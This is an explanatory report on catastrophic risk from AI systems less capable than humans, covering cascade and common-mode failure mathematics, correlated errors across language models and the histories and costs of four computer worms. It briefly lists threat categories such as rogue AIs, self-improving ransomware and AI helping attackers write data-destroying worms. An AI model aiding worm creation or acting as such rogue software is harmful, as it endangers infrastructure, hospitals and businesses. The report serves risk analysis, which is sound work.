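# Catastrophic risk from AI systems less capable than humans

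## Which systems and which harms are meant

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated programs that could do nothing but trade did much of the buying and selling, faster than people could react.

Catastrophic risk from AI systems less capable than humans is the possibility that such systems will do harm on a very large scale. They are dangerous because they act quickly and run in huge numbers of identical copies, and because people connect them to things that can kill. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe instead concerns superhuman systems, which surpass people across most intellectual tasks and may escape human control for that reason.

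Both parts of the name are vague. "Less capable than humans" covers everything from a ten-line script to a chatbot that writes decent code, and "catastrophic" can mean 51 casualties or human extinction.

### Three kinds of limited system

The simplest systems are fixed programs, which apply rules a programmer wrote in advance and learn nothing from what happens. One example is a trading program that sells when the price falls below a set level. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, is usually a fixed program too. Whether fixed programs count as AI is debatable. Under SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025, an AI model must be able to "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. A price trigger barely meets that definition. But fixed programs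 have to be part of the subject, because much of the real damage available to study came from them, and a learned system in the same position would have the same speed and reach.

A narrow AI system handles only one kind of task, though it may do that task better than every human expert. Developers train many narrow systems on examples instead of writing out the rules. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites the prediction of protein structures, where AI already outperforms people, and a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to design poisons. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, though it could not hold a conversation or make any of the chemicals itself.

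Small general-purpose models are broader than narrow systems. This breadth is usually called general capability, meaning the range of different tasks a system can do at a useful level, compared with a person's range. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the California law, draws much the same line by defining a "foundation model" as one that learned from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many distinct tasks. A small model of this type can draft a letter, translate it and repair a short program, but a competent person would still do better at most work that takes judgement or persistence. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

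### Why "below human" is not one level

The abilities of AI systems are too uneven for a single number to show how far a system falls below people. In November 2026, Google researchers published a good measurement of this unevenness, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They gave 18 models from leading developers 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants so that the researchers could check whether a model solves a problem every time or only sometimes.

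The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and reached 100% with several tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency across repeated runs and all four variants, the average for these models dropped to 85.8%. Other models dropped much further. One solved at least 98.5% of the questions when given several tries, but only 18.6% consistently. These percentages don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five test models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

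Which of the two scores matters depends on the job. A program that runs part of a power grid has to be right every time. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors occur independently and nobody catches them, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is less than one half. An attacker's program can fail at thousands of machines and lose very little, as long as it gets into some. Unreliability therefore makes a weak system more dangerous in the first job and perhaps only slightly less dangerous in the second.

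Most of the remaining mistakes involve visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common types of mistake as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses.

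On text, the gap between people and models has narrowed a great deal. SimpleBench is a set of just over 200 everyday puzzles and trick questions. Its makers used to report that ordinary people outscored every model on it, with 83.7% against 81.9% for the best model, but they have now struck out that statement. The human figure is imprecise because it came from only nine people.

This report covers AI systems whose general capability falls short of a person's, either because they can do a much smaller range of tasks or because they do most of the range worse. A system can be superhuman at one task, such as placing share orders in a fraction of a second, and still belong to this group. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are outside it and matter here only as a comparison, because they surpass people at much difficult work. Kelly and colleagues mention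 gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a model may fail at a simple task like counting mugs, but that does not make it "less capable than humans" in the sense used here.

### A scale of harm

Under SB 53, according to the California Assembly analysis, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law applies this test only to frontier models, so it would not cover a computer worm that killed thousands. The thresholds are still a useful minimum for any system.

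Researchers who study threats to humanity use a far higher threshold. In their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) wrote that ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, as in an influenza pandemic, would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, as in a major earthquake, would not. They deliberately left the range between these figures vague. Measured in lives, their upper figure is about 200,000 times California's threshold, which largely explains why people who use the word "catastrophic" so often misunderstand each other. Many past events have killed more than ten million people, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The examples they list are wars, famines, diseases and tyrannies, and none is an accident with a machine.

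Grey and Segerie (2025) use a different threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where "catastrophic" means harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population and from which recovery is possible. That is about 800 million people today, but the figure counts people affected, not people killed, so it can't be compared directly with Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as an example of the second. Unlike a global catastrophe, an existential one leaves no chance to recover or to learn from the experience. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much worse this makes it is a question of values. The answer depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist.

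| Level | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local harm | At most 50 people dead or seriously injured, and at most $1 billion in damage | A power cut in one region |
| Catastrophic by SB 53's numbers | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A major earthquake |
| Undecided zone | Between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion in losses | None agreed |
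| Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or more, or $10 trillion in losses or more, with recovery possible | An influenza pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of most future prospects | A worldwide tyranny that never ends |

The scale is rough, and its monetary measure is the weakest part. The Californian threshold concerns property damage and the 2008 scale concerns economic loss, and neither fits a fall in share prices that reverses within the hour very well. Counting only the people killed directly would also place a long power or water failure too low on the scale, because, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, much of the damage in many types of disaster comes from second-order effects on social order.

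The table also leaves out probability, which Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as a part of severity, separate from how many people are affected and how badly. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike from craters and past impacts, but no such data exist for many other risks, so analysts have to rely on analogy and judgement.

### Narrow AI in Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

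In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen possible AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what acts. They expect AI to become more powerful over time, so the AI's level of power roughly indicates how long there is to prepare. Knowing who or what acts shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

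Their lowest level is narrow AI. Next is "young AI", which is more able than most people and can improve itself, and the highest is "mature AI", which has taken over the world. They divide the narrow level into the systems of their own day and the "robotic brains" they expected soon, such as self-driving cars, military drones and home robots. The table below gives their examples for both, with three of their columns on an AI's goals merged into one row.

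| Who or what acts | Narrow AI of 2018 | "Robotic brains" |
|---|---|---|
| People, by mistake | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robotic army |
| People who want to kill | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
| People taking a risk for gain | Decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI | Early adoption of untested AI |
| The AI, through errors and bugs | (empty) | Self-improving ransomware |
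| An AI whose goals are wrong, or are those of malevolent people | (empty) | (empty) |
| Many parties interacting | Unemployment | An economy that grows without people |
| AI as a tool with no agency | Help with other weapons of mass destruction | A super-addictive drug |
| Nobody, because AI is missing | (empty) | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled |

Turchin and Denkenberger's table has no example of a narrow AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing bad goals, and every entry for the systems of 2018 begins with something that people do, alone or together. They infer from this dependence on people, in one sentence, that methods for controlling a superintelligent AI would probably not fit narrow AI. This may be too strong, because limits on what a program can reach, or a reliable way to switch it off, would seem to help with both. The inference is more convincing for research on giving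 an AI the right goals, which can do little about a price trigger or a worm.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks differently but reach a similar conclusion. They name four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, AI races between firms or states, accidents in the organisations that build and run AI, and rogue AIs. Only the last involves, by definition, AI more intelligent than people.

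Parts of Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 scheme have aged badly. It relied on a 2017 survey that put even odds on human-level AI by 2061, and its levels of AI don't include a model that can prove theorems but miscounts everyday objects. They also use "global catastrophe" more strictly than Bostrom and Cirkovic do, to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, which would put everything in their table at or near the existential end of the scale. Some entries don't belong there. The table includes unemployment, for example, although their introduction sets technological unemployment aside as a different kind of problem.

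The narrow-AI threat that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss at greatest length is computer viruses with some learned ability. They think a virus that hit only one of the domains they discuss, such as civilian infrastructure, would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. In their view, a global catastrophe would be possible if many such viruses appeared at once or one could infect almost every computerised system, and if the makers had designed for maximum damage. Even then, a gradual arrival would reduce the danger, since antivirus companies could prepare and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems. A virus in the control systems for nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe without infecting many of them. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities of all these scenarios to future work.

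## How systems of limited ability can cause large harm

An AI system can do great damage without understanding what it is doing if it has some of four properties: speed, a large number of copies, uniformity among those copies, and authority over something dangerous. Each property can be measured without knowing how intelligent the system is. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on trading programs, social media bots and other automated actors, and concluded that even "simple unintelligent artificial agents" can produce unintended outcomes when they are numerous and depend on one another.

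### Speed

Suppose a fault makes a bank's software send some payments twice, and each duplicate sets off more, so the number of faulty payments doubles every 10 seconds. If the staff take 200 seconds to notice and stop it, the number doubles 20 times, and one faulty payment becomes about a million. In general, if a process doubles every d seconds and people take T seconds to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

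If the staff respond in 100 seconds instead, only 10 doublings occur, producing about 1,000 faulty payments. Halving the response time therefore cuts the damage by a factor of about 1,000. Changing the software's capability may affect the damage much less. A more capable program that picked payments ten times as large would do ten times the damage, and a less capable one that picked smaller payments might do a tenth of it. Response time matters more because the number of faulty payments grows exponentially with it, while the damage is only proportional to the size of each payment.

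This comparison has limits. A cleverer system might also find a way to spread faster, and halving d increases the harm as much as doubling T does. Growth also stops when there is nothing left to affect. If the bank has only 1,000 payments waiting, the fault reaches nearly all of them within 100 seconds, so cutting the response from 200 seconds to 100 prevents almost no harm.

People can shorten their response time only so much. If the harm doubles every hundredth of a second, it can double 100 times before a person who takes one second to react does anything, which is enough to reach every bank account in the world. Academics writing about AI risk often mention speed but seldom measure it. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) list rapid operation among 50 sources of risk they found in 86 papers, but they don't judge how plausible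 any of them is.

### Copies and authority

A controller that makes one serious mistake in a million decisions is more dependable than most people. But if 100,000 identical controllers each make 1,000 decisions a day, they make about 100 serious mistakes a day. Scale matters more for software than for people because copying software costs almost nothing, while training another person takes years.

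Authority can be measured by the most harm that a single unchecked action can do. The same faulty line of code can do far more harm in the gates of a dam above a city than in a thermostat. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) blamed the growing damage from disasters on stores of hazardous substances, crowded settlements in risky places, and concentrated power over infrastructure. An American Scientist review of the book in which he made this case at length gives dams and explosive, toxic or flammable materials as examples of these stores.

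The average harm per day is the number of copies of the system multiplied by the number of decisions each copy makes per day, the error rate, and the average harm per error. The system's ability mainly affects the error rate, so a competent system with a lot of authority can be more dangerous than an error-prone one with none.

An average of 100 small mistakes a day is a nuisance but rarely a catastrophe. Mistakes are much more dangerous when they happen together, either because one causes another or because they share a cause.

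### When one failure triggers another

In a cascade, each failure triggers others. Let m be the average number of failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure leads to m more, those lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total is 1 + m + m² + ... = 1/(1−m).

| Average number triggered by each failure (m) | Average total from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
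| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 10 to 100. If a system's m is already close to 1, a change that is hard to notice can make the system far more dangerous.

At m = 1, each failure triggers one more on average, and the expected total number of failures grows without limit, capped in a real system only by the system's size. Most cascades still end early, but their sizes follow a power law, according to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), so very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. When m is above 1, cascades either die out while small or spread through much of the system. If m is 1.1 and the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, about 82% of cascades still die out. An operator therefore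 has a 38% chance of seeing five harmless cascades in a row and may conclude that the system is safe.

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimates m for power lines, where m is the average number of further outages each outage triggers. It uses 14 years of records from a large North American utility and counts outages less than an hour apart as one cascade. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first stage. On average, m was 0.28, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. In cascades linked to bad weather, m was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the others. Part of that difference may not be due to cascading, because a storm can knock out several lines independently within an hour.

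These values are far below 1, but large cascades still happened. Dobson and colleagues found that 0.7% of cascades, or about three a year, included ten or more outages. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fitted the sizes of such cascades with a heavy-tailed distribution, under which losing ten lines is about 360 times rarer than losing one, so a utility that has hundreds of cascades a year will still see ten-line losses.

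The formula is also a simplification. In a real power grid, for example, m can rise during a cascade as the surviving lines take on more load. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this kind of model to blackouts and acknowledges that it leaves out the physics of the grid. But the model needs only a fairly small set of records to estimate m and then predict total outages.

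### When failures share a cause

If 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious computer failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that a tenth of each bank's risk comes from one payment service that they all use. The service fails on one day in a thousand, and all 100 banks fail with it. The probability that every bank fails on the same day rises from 10^-200 to about one in a thousand, or roughly once every three years. The average number of failures stays at about one a day, with 0.9 from the banks' own faults and 0.1 from the shared service, so monitoring only the average would not reveal the change.

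In what engineers call a common-mode failure, many units fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a way of making decisions. Identical copies of a program are an extreme case because they share every flaw, and the same input can trigger a flaw in all of them.

How often pairs of banks fail together is useful but incomplete evidence of how likely they are to all fail at once. In the example, the correlation between any two banks is about 0.1. Suppose instead that there is no shared service and that general conditions push every bank's risk smoothly up and down from day to day. With the same average risk and the same correlation, the probability that all 100 fail together can be as low as about 3 in 10^15 (if the daily risk follows a beta distribution), which is hundreds of billions of times lower than in the example.

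### Shared errors among AI models

Researchers call the spread of one decision-making system across many users "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same errors. The related component-sharing hypothesis is that models built on the same data or base model will tend to fail on the same cases.

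Using models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

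Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. This comparison overstates the problem, since some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and any sensible method would have ranked them near the bottom.

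A similar objection applies to the leaderboard results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models may agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. The paper reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each answer option. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

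In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, even though these probably share much of their design and training. Excess agreement appeared only after they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample have the same flaw, the method treats the questions that expose it as hard questions. Correcting for difficulty can therefore hide similarity between models where it is greatest. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened with the first leaderboard.

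*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a simpler correction for difficulty on 62 tasks. Within one group of frontier models, the average correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This is some evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the correlation, but only for that group.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from three rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation arises because the errors depend on the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "30%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small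 as the one it estimated.

The probability that every model fails at once matters most for a catastrophe, and none of these figures measures it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model predicted 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. A shared component would produce this pattern, but so would a few exceptionally hard problems or mistakes in the answer key, since the result rests on only 17 problems.

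A second model can't catch the first one's mistake if it makes the same mistake, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model with different training may help against a shared flaw but not against a problem that defeats every model. There is good evidence that models from different companies don't fail independently, but much weaker evidence on how much shared training is to blame. This evidence comes from test questions, forecasts and a simulated job market, and none of it comes from software that runs payments or power lines.

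### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it as a book in 1984. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which the theory rests. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand right away. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly affects many others. Tight coupling raises m and leaves less time to respond, while interactive complexity makes it hard to know m in advance.

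Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He reasoned that small failures are inevitable, that some will combine in unexpected ways, and that the effects will spread before anyone understands them. He concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, including existing nuclear power plants.

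In his view, adding backup parts does not solve the problem, because they make the system more complex and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal behind the first, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that trust in the spare seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

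The theory covers fewer disasters than people often assume. In his 2012 essay, Perrow wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe. Fukushima's operator later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow took a similar view of the 2008 financial crisis because, although tight coupling let the failures spread, many people had seen them coming.

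Other researchers replied by studying dangerous organisations that seldom failed. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined a Californian electricity grid, US air traffic control and flight operations on aircraft carriers. A carrier replaces almost its whole crew about every 40 months, yet it launches and lands aircraft dependably, which the researchers attribute partly to constant retraining. Even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck must stop operations if they see a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, writes that such organisations also let whoever knows most make the decision in an emergency, regardless of rank, and have a second person watch critical work.

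Roberts concedes that the field has never agreed on what counts as a high-reliability organisation and that researchers usually chose their cases because they expected them to be reliable. Such cases can't show that the organisations' habits made them safe, since less safe organisations may have had the same habits.

Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers coupled it loosely, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. Dulac and colleagues reasonably conclude that these cases support Perrow more than they refute him. But Perrow was wrong to rate whole industries at once. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. Engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple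 a system, though loosening it makes the system somewhat less efficient.

Their position fits the evidence better than either of the others, and it is especially important for fast software. The habits of high-reliability organisations work only if someone has time to notice trouble and act. A sailor has time to stop a landing, but nobody has time to interrupt a process that doubles every hundredth of a second, so most of the protection has to come from the software's design.

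### What limits a cascade

Spare capacity reduces the number of further failures that each failure causes. If ten power lines share a load equally and each runs at 85% of its limit, the failure of one raises the other nine to about 94%, and they keep working. If each runs at 95%, the same failure pushes the others to about 106%, and all of them overload. The threshold is 90%, so a modest increase in everyday load can turn a harmless fault into the loss of every line. Owners have a reason to run close to that threshold, because unused capacity costs money and earns nothing on an ordinary day.

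Separation limits how far a cascade can spread. Perrow's example is the rule that kept ordinary banking apart from investment banking in the United States, which was adopted after the crash that began the Great Depression and lasted until 1999. Separation is harder in a power grid than a map suggests. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) points out that the next line to fail may be very far from the last. The paper's method uses many simulated cascades to work out which components influence which others. It can also identify critical components that, if improved, would substantially reduce the risk of a large blackout.

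Diversity reduces the share of risk that comes from a common cause, but it does not lower the average risk. If the 100 banks split evenly between two independent payment services, each of which fails on one day in a thousand, both services fail together on only one day in a million. However, at least half the banks now go down on two days in a thousand instead of one.

Real diversity is hard to achieve with AI models. Tieman and Markou (2026) warn in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that the number of models or suppliers is a poor guide to whether they will fail independently. They compared 38 models by how much structure their written answers shared, then picked groups of five that differed most. When each group decided by majority vote, it gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. This gain is useful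 but small compared with the difference between having one shared payment service and having two.

An automatic halt replaces the human response time with a machine's. Suppose the bank's software must stop as soon as it has sent 50 duplicate payments. It stops within a minute if the number of duplicates doubles every 10 seconds, and within a tenth of a second if it doubles every hundredth of a second. The damage is about the same in both cases because the number of duplicates triggers the halt. Stock exchanges use a similar rule, called a circuit breaker, to suspend trading when prices move too far too fast.

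Halts have their own dangers. If the limit is too low, ordinary busy days will trigger a halt, and staff may be tempted to switch the mechanism off. Disconnecting an overloaded power line protects that line but moves its load onto others, which helped spread the North American blackout of 2003. A halt also needs to be independent of the system it is meant to stop. If the counter for duplicate payments is part of the payment software, one bug can both create duplicates and disable the counter.

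## Computer worms and the damage they have done

Worms are a good test of these ideas because they are simple programs with a long record of harm. None of the four worms below could learn or plan. The costliest caused about $10 billion in damage, probably mostly to companies whose computers it never infected.

### Four worms

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed many computers until they were unusable. The usual figure of 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those then online, was only a guess. The worm destroyed no files, and programmers at several universities analyzed it and shared fixes within days. The research firm Forrester, in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, counts it among the disasters that showed the internet needed security rules and laws.

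Slammer spread too fast for a response like that. It appeared on Saturday 25 January 2003 and infected computers running a Microsoft database program. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have taken about ten hours to reach the same number.

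A second article by the same researchers, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), put the total at 75,000 machines or more. Slammer reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The whole program was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences, and contained programming mistakes. It had no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic it created cut off networks, led airlines to cancel flights, and disabled cash machines and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Washington State.

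That traffic also slowed the worm, because after about three minutes many networks had no bandwidth left. Many sites began to block it within an hour, which eased the congestion but came too late to limit the spread, since nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that people cannot respond to a worm this fast and that defences have to be automatic. They also warned that running uncommon software gives less protection than people had assumed, since a worm as fast as Slammer could find 20,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet in under an hour.

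WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on Friday 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The worm locked devices at only 34 of them. The other 46 had trouble for other reasons, such as switching off their email as a precaution, and some staff went back to pen and paper.

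The worm also infected 595 GP practices. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and emergency departments in five areas had to send some patients elsewhere. A security researcher ended the worst of the attack that evening by activating a kill switch in the program.

The NHS could have avoided most of this. Its digital agency had told hospitals in March and April to install the relevant updates, but had no power to make them do so. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. In a statement quoted on the ICO's page *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic security could have prevented it.

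NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, attributes it to Russia and estimates that it infected about 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. The total relies on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, so it may be well off. NotPetya made files unrecoverable. It encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every one in an American hospital network.

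The worm was aimed at Ukraine but also reached foreign companies that did business there. The Danish shipping company Maersk could not take new orders, and queues formed at some of its 76 port terminals, as Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) describes. The company lost business equal to about 70,000 standard containers over two weeks, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk*.

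Nobody found a way to halt NotPetya everywhere at once. Maersk contained it by shutting down its own systems and took until 9 July to recover, at an estimated cost to the company of $200 million to $300 million, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017; the headline is in Australian dollars). Halstead and Righetti recount that the worm nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, and that a backup server in Ghana survived only because a local power cut had happened to disconnect it.

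### How large the damage was

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. Eight companies outside Ukraine had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues compared these companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim, and found that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. About 80% of the measured loss therefore came from disruption passed down supply chains.

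The $9.1 billion total could be too high, because rival firms may have picked up some of the lost sales and others may only have been delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. A second method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust this method less and settle on roughly $10 billion.

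The evidence on WannaCry's cost is weaker. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $1 billion by scaling up from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million, but the UK health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If each infected machine had cost as much as one infected by NotPetya, the total would be about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat that as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to the machines it infected.

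| Worm | Machines infected | Damage | What limited it | Place on the scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Perhaps 6,000 | Unusable computers | Programmers shared fixes | Local harm |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Lost connections, cancelled flights | It ran out of network capacity and new victims | Probably local harm |
| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 | $1 billion to $4 billion | A kill switch | Around SB 53's threshold |
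| NotPetya (2017) | About 670,000 | $3 billion to $10 billion | Victims disconnected their systems | Above SB 53's threshold, at the edge of the undecided zone |

The last two places are generous because SB 53 counts property damage, and much of the cost of both worms was lost business. None of the four worms is confirmed to have killed anyone, although harm from delayed treatment would have been hard to detect. The NHS, for example, did not record how many ambulances it diverted during WannaCry.

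Halstead and Righetti estimate that worse versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion of damage. They doubt the total could go much higher, partly because costs don't keep rising in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest would add less damage. $100 billion is a hundredth of the $10 trillion in damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as a clear case of global catastrophe.

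### Why major worms became rare

Major worms used to be much more common. Halstead and Righetti use a list by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer of 17 worms from 1998 to 2023 that each affected many companies and, according to at least one public source, cost more than $800 million. Thirteen of them appeared from 1999 to 2004, and only four have appeared since, one in 2007, one in 2008 and two in 2017. Some early worms spread very widely. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million machines in 2000, roughly 200 times as many as WannaCry did.

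The list's cost figures are poor, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. Estimates for the 2003 worm SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single hearing in the US Congress. The decline the list shows also covers major worms of all kinds, many of which only clogged networks or sent spam. Only four of the 17 worms damaged data, two in 2000 and 2001 and two in 2017, which is too few to show a trend.

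Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real and credit better security. Most early worms spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's new filters were stopping over 90% of unwanted messages. Microsoft also began issuing security updates on a regular schedule in 2003. In 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Writing a successful worm became much harder. One study estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of work, while Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at a state's level of skill.

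Some of the decline may have happened because attackers lost interest. A worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention and earns little. The criminals behind Conficker, which infected about ten million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had become too conspicuous. WannaCry, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to North Korea, collected about $250,000, while a targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought the same country $81 million. But this explains less about hobbyists, who wrote many of the early worms for fun, notoriety or to cause trouble. Their disappearance is the best evidence that defence was the main cause of the decline.

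The defences that worked were in place before an attack began, and a few large companies had switched them on for everybody. These defences fail when people don't install updates. Microsoft had released fixes about six months before Slammer, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya.

### Halstead and Righetti's risk model

AI could bring destructive worms back by helping people write them, if many people would release such a worm but can't write one. Halstead and Righetti built their model to estimate how much damage that would add. In this scenario, AI only helps a person write the worm, which may be as simple as WannaCry. Their model leaves out worms that change their own code after release, and worms that carry an AI model are a separate threat.

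The model divides possible attackers into five classes. For each class it multiplies three quantities:

- **Willingness:** the probability that at least one member would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to.
- **Capability:** the probability that a member could make one.
- **Damage:** the economic cost of the attack, between $1 billion and $150 billion.

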